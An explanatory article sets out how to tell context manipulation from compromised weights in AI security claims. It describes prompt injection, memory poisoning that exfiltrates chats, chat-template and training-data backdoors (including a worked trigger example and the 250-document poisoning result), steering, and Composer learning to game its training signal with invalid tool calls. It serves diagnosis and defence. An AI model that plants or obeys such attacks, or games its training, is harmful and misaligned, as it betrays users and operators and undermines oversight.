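# Telling manipulated context from compromised weights in AI security claims

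## What weights and context are, and what each kind of claim asserts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model receives for one answer, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results that the surrounding software has added. When a model misbehaves, somebody may have put bad text in its context or tampered with its weights, and people use "hacked" and "poisoned" for both.

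Manipulated context and compromised weights need very different repairs. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful document that a model has been looking up, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### How a model produces an answer

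A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the context and the weights it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. An answer y is therefore a draw from a probability distribution. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), like much of the technical literature, writes that distribution as p(y | x, θ), with x for the input and θ for the weights. In words:

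y ~ p(y | context, weights)

Nothing in this loop changes the weights. The same weights and context can give different answers on two runs because each answer is sampled separately, so a claim about what a model does should be understood as a claim about how often it does it.

A chatbot with fixed weights can refer back to what its user typed ten minutes ago only because the application sends the earlier text again. In *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, Anthropic tells them to send the full history with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude, since a developer may write them. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies will also store a conversation on their own servers, but this changes only who keeps the text. OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier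 text in a chain of responses as input every time. A session is one conversation or agent run whose accumulated text goes to the model again at each turn.

Memory features also add to the context without changing the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude appears to remember a user because it can consult a separate database, like an attached file, and that telling a model it did well in a chat has no effect on its weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, also leaves the weights unchanged.

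Learning from the prompt can look just like learning in the weights, though, if one sees only the output. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyses the transformer block, the repeated unit from which most language models are built, and shows that running it with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly different weights. The stored weights do not change, and the equivalent shift disappears when the context is removed. The output alone therefore cannot show whether a behaviour comes from the context or the weights. To find out, one has to change one of them while keeping the other fixed.

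Weights can change between answers. Companies usually train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, then repeat the cycle for the next version. Each saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. A user who sees odd behaviour in the morning and cannot reproduce it in the afternoon may be using a different checkpoint.

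Some research systems break the rule. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares frozen models with ones that have "fast weights", which update while the model works through a document in chunks. A hostile document given to such a system would be bad context and would also change the weights. The formula also assumes that nobody has tampered with the serving software. One attack in *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on open models, steers the model by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, so it needs no change to the prompt or the stored weights. The two-part formula holds for an ordinary deployed chatbot on servers that haven't been tampered with, and the rest of the vocabulary fits it.

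### The names of the attacks

Developers train the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning to turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that acts through tools such as a browser or a terminal. The system prompt is text that the software places in the context ahead of the user's messages. It contains the operator's standing instructions and is not part of either training stage.

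Prompt injection works through the context. An attacker places instructions in content the model will read, a web page or an email, say, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the problem to the fact that language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, and compares it to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of hiding database commands in a web form. In a jailbreak the attacker is usually the user, who words a request so that the model drops its restrictions, for instance by having it play a character who has none. (NIST also counts instructions typed by the user as "direct" prompt injection, so the two terms overlap in practice.)

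Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour trained or edited into the weights that appears only when the context contains a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves well until the trigger appears.

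*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of how a backdoor works. An attacker fine-tunes a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that it is Quito. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, is close to 100%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays at about 88%, so the owner has no reason to look for a backdoor.

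A trigger can be ordinary text that a reader wouldn't recognize as an attack. One of the poisoned models in *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of methods for detecting poisoning, produces negative text about a particular entity when a prompt merely mentions it.

### The two claims

Both kinds of security claim are about what would have happened if the context or the weights had been different. Knowing which replacement would stop the behaviour doesn't always show which of the two was tampered with. It does for a plain injection, where removing the planted instruction stops the behaviour and loading a fresh copy of the same weights changes nothing. For a backdoor, replacing either the context or the weights stops the behaviour. For a jailbreak, the result depends on which weights are substituted. *BackdoorLLM* ran a set of harmful requests on untampered models and found that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied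 with 84% of them and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat with 11%. Replacing Mistral with LLaMA would have stopped most of the harmful answers, even though nobody had compromised Mistral.

So the replacements for the suspect weights and context have to be specific. Let θ₁ be the suspect checkpoint and θ₀ a known-good checkpoint of the same model, one whose history the investigator trusts. Let c₁ be the suspect context and c₀ a clean context with the same task but without the suspect material. Write r(c, θ) for the rate at which the behaviour appears with context c and weights θ.

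A claim of context-level manipulation asserts that known-good weights also misbehave when given the suspect context (r(c₁, θ₀) is high) and behave when given the clean one (r(c₀, θ₀) is low). Under this claim, the text caused the misbehavior and the weights were not changed.

A claim of weight-level compromise asserts that there is some context c in which the suspect weights θ₁ misbehave and the known-good weights θ₀ do not, so r(c, θ₁) is high and r(c, θ₀) is low. It also asserts that this difference comes from an unauthorised change, made through the training data, the training process or the stored weights, which no rate of misbehaviour can establish.

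*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) uses mathematical notation to make much the same distinction, between attackers who perturb the training data or the parameters and attackers who perturb the prompt while the deployed parameters stay frozen. Microsoft similarly distinguishes inference manipulation from model manipulation.

A weight-level property is a behaviour that lies in the weights, whether or not anyone tampered with them. Mistral's tendency to comply is one example. A jailbreak exploits a property of this kind. The weakness was in the weights before the user typed anything and remains there unchanged afterwards, which is why the same jailbreak can work on another person's untouched copy. "The model has a vulnerability" and "someone has compromised the model" are both claims about weights, but the first does not support the second.

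A backdoor attack needs both altered weights and a trigger in the context. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) splits the attack into an injection phase, in which the adversary alters the parameters, and an activation phase, in which the adversary supplies the trigger. "Injection" here refers to changing the weights, not to adding text to the context as in "prompt injection". NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, although an attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need to control the training data.

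### The crossed comparison

The definitions translate into an experiment with four cells. Run the suspect and the known-good checkpoint, each on the suspect and on the clean context, many times over, and record how often the behaviour appears. With invented rates, a pure injection and a pure backdoor look like this:

| Case | Checkpoint | Clean context | Suspect context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Known-good | 0% | 80% |
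| Prompt injection | Suspect | 0% | 80% |
| Backdoor | Known-good | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor | Suspect | 0% | 90% |

The rows match under the injection, so the weights make no difference. The backdoor behaviour appears only when the altered weights receive the trigger. An investigator with only the suspect checkpoint would see 0% and 80% in one case and 0% and 90% in the other, and could not tell the two cases apart.

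The injection and the backdoor differ in how much the suspect context raises the rate under the suspect weights, minus how much it does so under the known-good weights. The result is 80 − 80 = 0 points for the injection and 90 − 0 = 90 points for the backdoor.

Measured backdoors can come close to the ideal. *BackdoorLLM* poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat so that a trigger word would make it refuse ordinary requests. The original model gave the planted refusal on 0.30% of prompts without the trigger and 0.21% with it. The poisoned model gave it on 2.50% without the trigger and 94.50% with it. The trigger therefore raised the refusal rate by about 92 points more in the poisoned model than in the original, and nearly all of that difference comes from the poisoned model's responses when the trigger was present.

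The same benchmark has a messier case, a Mistral-7B-Instruct model with a backdoor meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The poisoned model complied with 89.80% of them when the trigger was present, but the original model complied with 83.21% of the same triggered requests. The poisoning therefore added under 7 points, much less than the 89.80% figure alone suggests. It had a larger effect on requests without the trigger, where compliance fell from 84.47% to 57.92%. The 33-point difference between these two changes shows that the weights had changed, but most of the harmful compliance was already present in the original model.

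Manipulated context and compromised weights can also act together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an injected instruction succeeds 20% of the time on the known-good checkpoint and 80% on the suspect one. The instruction comes from the text, but a change in the weights explains most of its success. Neither is the sole cause, so a report should give all four rates.

The test can mislead if its controls are flawed. If the attacker poisoned data that went into both checkpoints, the "known-good" one also has the backdoor, the rows match, and the result looks like an injection. If the trigger is a topic, as in *ToxScreen*'s case, a clean context that deletes the suspicious document but keeps the topic still contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues added a useful control by also testing strings that resembled the trigger without matching it, which shows how narrowly the behaviour depends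 on the exact text.

A few clean reruns also can't rule out a behaviour, because one with a true rate of 5% will fail to appear in twenty runs about 36% of the time. A test that replaces the weights has to replace all of them. Khilar restored every weight that his detection method examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The comparison also clarifies some confusing names, because researchers call certain attacks backdoors although they never touch the weights. In BadChain, which *BackdoorLLM* includes, the attacker puts worked examples into the prompt, some of them containing a trigger and a corrupt reasoning step. The model copies that step when the trigger appears in the question. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the accuracy of LLaMA-3-70B from 88.5% to 0.9%. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar attack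 on models that fill in a table's missing labels from example rows in their context. The attacker marks some of those rows with a trigger pattern and a false label. The paper classes this backdoor as "context-time", since the attacker cannot modify the weights. That seems right, because removing the planted examples also removes the link between trigger and behaviour.

### What location leaves open

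Reports tend to conflate whether a change is in the weights or the context with how long its effect lasts, how many users it reaches, who caused it, and whether it was intentional.

Duration is the easiest to confuse with location, because the two typically go together. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies prompt injection and jailbreaks as "transient" and poisoning as "persistent". But an injected instruction saved to memory can return across sessions, while a fault in one of Cursor's checkpoints might last less than a day. The word "poisoning" also no longer reliably refers to the weights. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has separate entries for "Prompt Injection" and "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 list for language models. Its newer list for agents includes "Memory & Context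 Poisoning", which OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) illustrates with a persistent prompt injection, so an agent with a "poisoned" memory may have clean weights.

The number of people affected also doesn't depend on whether the compromise is in the context or the weights. A system prompt is only context, but an operator's software sends it with every conversation, so one bad edit affects every user of the product at once. A tampered fine-tune that a single customer runs is a weight-level compromise, but it affects only that customer. If thousands of people report the same behaviour on the same day, that is evidence of a shared cause, which could be either a system prompt or a checkpoint.

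Composer shows that a behaviour in the weights need not come from an attacker or be intended by anyone. Jackson and colleagues report that their training pipeline at first threw out examples in which the model's tool call (a request to read a file or run a command) was invalid. An invalid call was therefore never penalised, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The behaviour came from Cursor's own authorised training, and nobody there wanted it. Yet a comparison with an earlier checkpoint in the same context could show a high rate under the new weights and a low rate under the old, as it could for a deliberate compromise, so telling the two apart requires the history of the training run.

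## Effects that last although the weights are unchanged

An assistant can misbehave on Monday and again the following week in a fresh conversation without anyone having changed the model. The software around the model stores text and puts it back into the context, and an effect can last as long as that text does. Where the software stores the text determines how far the effect reaches and what it takes to remove it.

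### Persistent memory

A memory feature saves facts, preferences and instructions, usually for a single user or a single agent. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, write the process as two steps:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

At the start of session t, the retrieval step ρ searches the memory M_{t−1} for entries relevant to the user's request x_t, and the software adds the resulting text c_t to the context. When the session ends, the update step U uses everything that happened in it, τ_t, to produce the new memory M_t. τ_t includes the emails and web pages the agent read, so a sentence that an attacker places in one email can return in the context many sessions later.

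Johann Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on Embrace The Red, describes an early demonstration from 2024. A user of ChatGPT's macOS app opened an untrusted page, and text on the page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory. In every new chat after that, ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server. OpenAI had closed his earlier report on planted memories as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left the app, but a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a shared file planted an instruction that ChatGPT carried out before answering each question.

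Ordinary companies have tried this as marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on what it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a favourable memory. The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the user's own assistant with a ready-made request to summarise a page and remember the company as, say, a trusted source. Microsoft gives no figure for how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory, and notes that the results varied between assistants and over time.

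Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a threat model published by the security company Forcepoint in the summer of 2026, describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a page with hidden text naming a fake booking provider as the official one. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake provider. The accompanying program illustrates the mechanism by looking for fixed phrases and repeating them. It contains no language model, so it doesn't show how often a real assistant would be deceived. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered the threat model that August. It also cites MINJA, an academic attack that planted records more than 95% of the time, and adds that a later paper considered the test conditions idealised.

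*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements because it tests saving, retrieval and use separately. The researchers used 700 pairs, each consisting of a realistic document and a false memory to plant. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's beliefs and manner, and in the other 200 it concerned actions with tools. The attacker could alter only the document. The researchers then tested 400 false memories in new conversations without the document, so that only the memory could continue the attack.

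| Model | Saved false preference or belief | Saved false memory about actions | Acted on it in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The saving rates come from setups in which the model decides what to remember. The last column covers only cases in which the software had retrieved a memory about actions. It did so 94–98% of the time when the new task was related to the memory, and 13–18% when it was not. From start to finish, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Most of the variation between models comes from the saving step, since they differ much less in what they do with a false memory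 once they have it.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their own tests, so this confirms that the shipped products are vulnerable but is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general. The selection presumably explains the gap between 24 out of 25 and the 6.5% in the table for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

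The saving rate also depends on the setup around the model, so two accurate tests of the same checkpoint can report very different vulnerability. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT and fewer in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. A carefully optimised warning in the system prompt cut GPT-5.4's rate for preferences and beliefs from 99.4% to zero. The same kind of warning held Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning.

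Other experiments found different rates. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents saved the planted text 98% of the time on average, and it later affected their behaviour at an average rate of 60%. Only agents whose memory software rewrites text before storing it saved the planted text less than 100% of the time. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that agents saved a malicious rule in 62–78% of runs, and that success rates in later sessions ranged from 31% to 93%. These rates shouldn't be averaged across studies, because each study used its own attack, tasks and memory software.

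Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but deleting the bad entry may not be enough to stop the behaviour. Yang and colleagues note that an agent which acts on a planted memory may write a new note about what it did, and that note can also carry the planted instruction. They therefore track whether a later session retrieved the original entry, a note derived from it, or both. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible to an attacker who plants text once and never returns. An owner who deletes the original entry and sees the behaviour come back might conclude that the cause must be in the weights, when the agent has kept a copy of the instruction in its memory.

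### Retrieved documents and search results

Many assistants search an operator's documents or the web before they answer. The retrieval software typically compares the question with passages from these sources and adds the closest matches to the context. A planted document therefore reaches anyone whose question retrieves it, on any account, and nobody else. In Faizan's scenario, the attacker writes the page to rank for searches about emergency travel bookings.

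From the outside, a manipulated document in a retrieval index can look very much like a backdoor triggered by a topic. For weeks, many unrelated users get the same wrong answer about one subject, while the model works normally on everything else. Running the same checkpoint with retrieval switched off distinguishes the two, because a backdoor in the weights would still work without the document.

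An operator can delete a document from its own collection, along with any copy in the search index. It can only block a page on someone else's website, and the attacker can put the same text at another address. Deleting the source also doesn't remove anything that an agent has already copied into its memory. In Faizan's example, the fake booking provider would remain in memory after the page that introduced it was removed.

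### System prompts and instruction files

A system prompt lasts until the operator edits it, and it reaches every user of the product. An edit made without hostile intent can also look like a change in the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that on April 16, 2026, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make answers shorter. Users were already complaining about quality, partly because of a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the context. When Anthropic tested the prompt line by line, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have different weights, and the company removed the new line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights had not changed.

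Agents often also have standing instructions in ordinary text files. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously and keeps files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md. The software loads some of these files into the context for each task, and the agent can edit them as it works, which makes them easier to attack than a system prompt that only the operator can change. OpenClaw also runs routine jobs on a schedule, such as checking email, so it may read a hostile message and alter its own files while nobody is watching.

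Zhang and colleagues tested this with a single email. The attack counted as a success only if the email planted a false memory in the agent's saved files, the agent's visible reply did not reveal this, and the email changed what the agent did in a later session. Across 56 test cases, it succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and running Sonnet 4.6.

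An instruction file affects everyone who runs an agent in its folder, which can be a whole team if the folder is a shared code repository. Restoring a clean version of the file fixes the problem. If the owner instead blames the weights and switches to a competitor's model, the attack may still work, because the new model will read the same file.

### Chat templates

Chat templates are the hardest case for the definitions because they can be stored in the same file as the weights. A chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into the text a model reads, with markers to show which parts come from the system, the user and the assistant. People who run open-weight models on their own machines often download them in the GGUF format, which packages the template with the weights. Volunteers make many of these files from the original developer's release, and users generally trust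 the template without checking it.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) changed the chat template and left the weights alone. Whenever a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template added a hidden instruction at the top of the context, before the operator's system prompt. Without the phrase, it produced the same text as the original. The researchers tested 18 models with each template, with and without the phrase, on 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template, and neither the phrase alone nor the altered template alone changed it by more than a couple of points. The two together reduced it to 15%. The wrong answers were still fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model said a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

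The method also worked on agents, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the hidden instruction succeeded 61%, 69% and 19% of the time on three models. A defence that puts markers around text from tools and websites made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrived as part of the system's own text. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also needs no retraining.

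Such a file reaches everyone who downloads it and every application they build on it. Restarting the software doesn't help, because it loads the same template again. Fogel and colleagues uploaded a poisoned model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and the site's security scans raised no warning. Restoring the original developer's template fixes the problem. Comparing the two templates line by line will reveal the addition, which was fewer than ten lines long. But organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a difference alone doesn't prove an attack.

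Tampering with a model file can look like compromised weights even when the weights are unchanged. The file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, no longer matches. The bad behaviour appears only when there is a trigger, and it comes back after every restart. If an investigator runs the crossed comparison by swapping the whole suspect file for a known-good one, the results will look exactly like those of a backdoor in the weights, with no bad behaviour in three cells and a high rate in the fourth.

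Swapping the model file replaces both the weights and the template, so it doesn't show which one caused the misbehavior. Whatever the template adds is part of the context, so the investigator needs to save the full text that the model received and give it to the known-good weights, which will also misbehave. The suspect weights will behave when given text from the original template. By the definitions, this is context-level manipulation, even though the attacker delivered it inside a model file. Someone tampered with the downloaded model but didn't compromise its weights, so the owner can keep them and replace a few lines of code in the template.

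### Filters, serving faults and steering

Some lasting effects come from software outside both the context and the weights, such as an output filter, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it and may block or change it. A filter affects everyone who uses the app that contains it, until the operator changes the filter. OpenAI has one that decides whether it is safe to display a link or an image. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT's website had this protection from December 2023, but the macOS app lacked it until September 2024. Although both used the same model, a planted memory could therefore leak a user's chats through the app by a route that the website blocked. A user can also mistake an answer blocked by a filter for a refusal by the model.

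Serving faults are errors in the machines and software that run the model. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton replying that the model file never changes and that every server loads the same file and runs exactly the same software. That is a good argument as long as the file and the software are both the same, but in August 2025 the software was not, even though the file had not changed.

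The Decoder reports that by the end of that month, developers were widely sharing examples of Claude's weak answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some users suspected that Anthropic had quietly made the model worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand and attributes the problems to three overlapping bugs.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context. It began on August 5 with about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One developer could get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one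 message sent to the wrong server.

Another bug occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It sometimes caused the step that picks the next token to exclude the most probable one. This depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

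Anthropic took weeks to work this out, even with full access to its own weights. Its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 9 its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs; the postmortem eight days later listed three. Users were right that something had changed, but they couldn't tell whether the problem was in the model or the server. In principle, they could have compared hosts, since other companies also host Claude. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs affected neither service. If a model behaves badly with one host and well with another, the weights are unlikely to be the cause, provided that both hosts are running the same checkpoint.

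Steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs. At a chosen layer, the serving software takes the list of numbers h that the layer has just produced and replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some behaviour, such as refusing requests, and α sets the strength. Researchers often find v by comparing a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Someone who controls the server can apply the same v to every answer for months, and users will see a lasting change in character although the prompt and the stored weights are as they were. It ends when the software stops adding the vector.

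Steering can have the same effect as editing the weights. Many layers compute Wx + b, where W and b are stored weights and x is the layer's input. Adding the steering term αv afterwards gives (Wx + b) + αv, which equals Wx + (b + αv). An attacker could therefore skip the steering software and write b + αv into the checkpoint, which would be a weight-level compromise. The answers on that server would be the same either way, but a copy of the edited checkpoint would misbehave on any other server too.

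## How weights are compromised: poisoned data, altered checkpoints and hardware faults

Writing a steering vector into a checkpoint requires access to the file. An attacker who can only publish web pages may not need that access, because a developer who trains on those pages will unknowingly change the weights. This poisoned data affects the official release and everything people build from it. Other attackers edit a finished checkpoint and pass it on, which affects anyone who runs that file or a copy of it. An attacker can also alter the copy loaded in a server's memory, which affects only that running copy and leaves the file unchanged.

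### Why training can leave a conditional behaviour

Training software feeds the model a stretch of text and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, is

L(θ) = −log p(next token | preceding text, θ)

After each batch of text, the software changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

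θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight changes the loss, and η is the step size.

Suppose that a few planted training documents contain a rare string followed by nonsense. Training reduces the loss on those documents by making nonsense more probable after the string. Because the string appears in no other documents, the same weights can also learn to continue ordinary text sensibly.

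A toy calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose a single score s determines the probability of nonsense after the string, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training on one planted example raises s by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate, so s rises fastest while p is low. With invented values of η = 0.05 and a starting score of s = −7, p rises from about 0.1% to 11% after 100 examples, 80% after 250 and 94% after 500. The number of clean documents doesn't affect the result, because none of them contains the string. A real model uses the same weights for all text, so clean documents could weaken the association, and only experiments can show by how much.

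### How many planted documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of planted documents.

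The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a widely used ratio. The other half were all of the two smallest sizes and trained on half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers trained each combination three times, with different random seeds.

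Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had then risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models.

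| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack works about equally well. If the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

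Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, which would fit the toy calculation.

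Souly and colleagues then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. With one mixture, the backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first but was later higher than with another mixture where it had fallen more slowly. Because they compared only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

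Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each with a refusal, to teach the model to refuse when the trigger was absent. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still did well on standard ability tests. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

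An attacker can easily put 250 pages on the web and may be able to get them into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. That is more than a thousand times the share of poisoned data that worked on the 13-billion-parameter models. But a developer's filters might remove pages of random tokens, and Souly and colleagues didn't try to get past such filters in their experiments.

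The researchers also say they didn't demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They chose gibberish partly because it can be measured before a model has learned to follow instructions. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the result is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can put a dangerous backdoor into a finished commercial assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) went further by planting backdoors that make agents run commands, and these survived clean post-training, according to Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *Lazare, veni foras*.

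An attacker who can reach the post-training data has far fewer clean examples to compete with. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less. Post-training data may also include user feedback or records of agents' actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

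Poisoned pretraining data compromises the developer's official checkpoint, so a matching hash doesn't show that the weights are clean. The known-good checkpoint in a crossed comparison therefore has to come from before the model was trained on the planted documents, or from a separate model trained without them.

### Tampering with a finished checkpoint

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and upload the result under a similar name. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to give one particular false answer and put it on Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

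Such attacks are cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. That is the price of altering a copy, and the attacker still has to persuade somebody to use it or already have access to a company's servers.

Zeng and colleagues point out that people often download models that a third party has fine-tuned, merged with another model or quantized, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. This makes it easier to spread an altered checkpoint, because such files never match the original developer's hash, even when they are harmless. Inside an AI company, the equivalent risk is an employee who can alter the weights before release.

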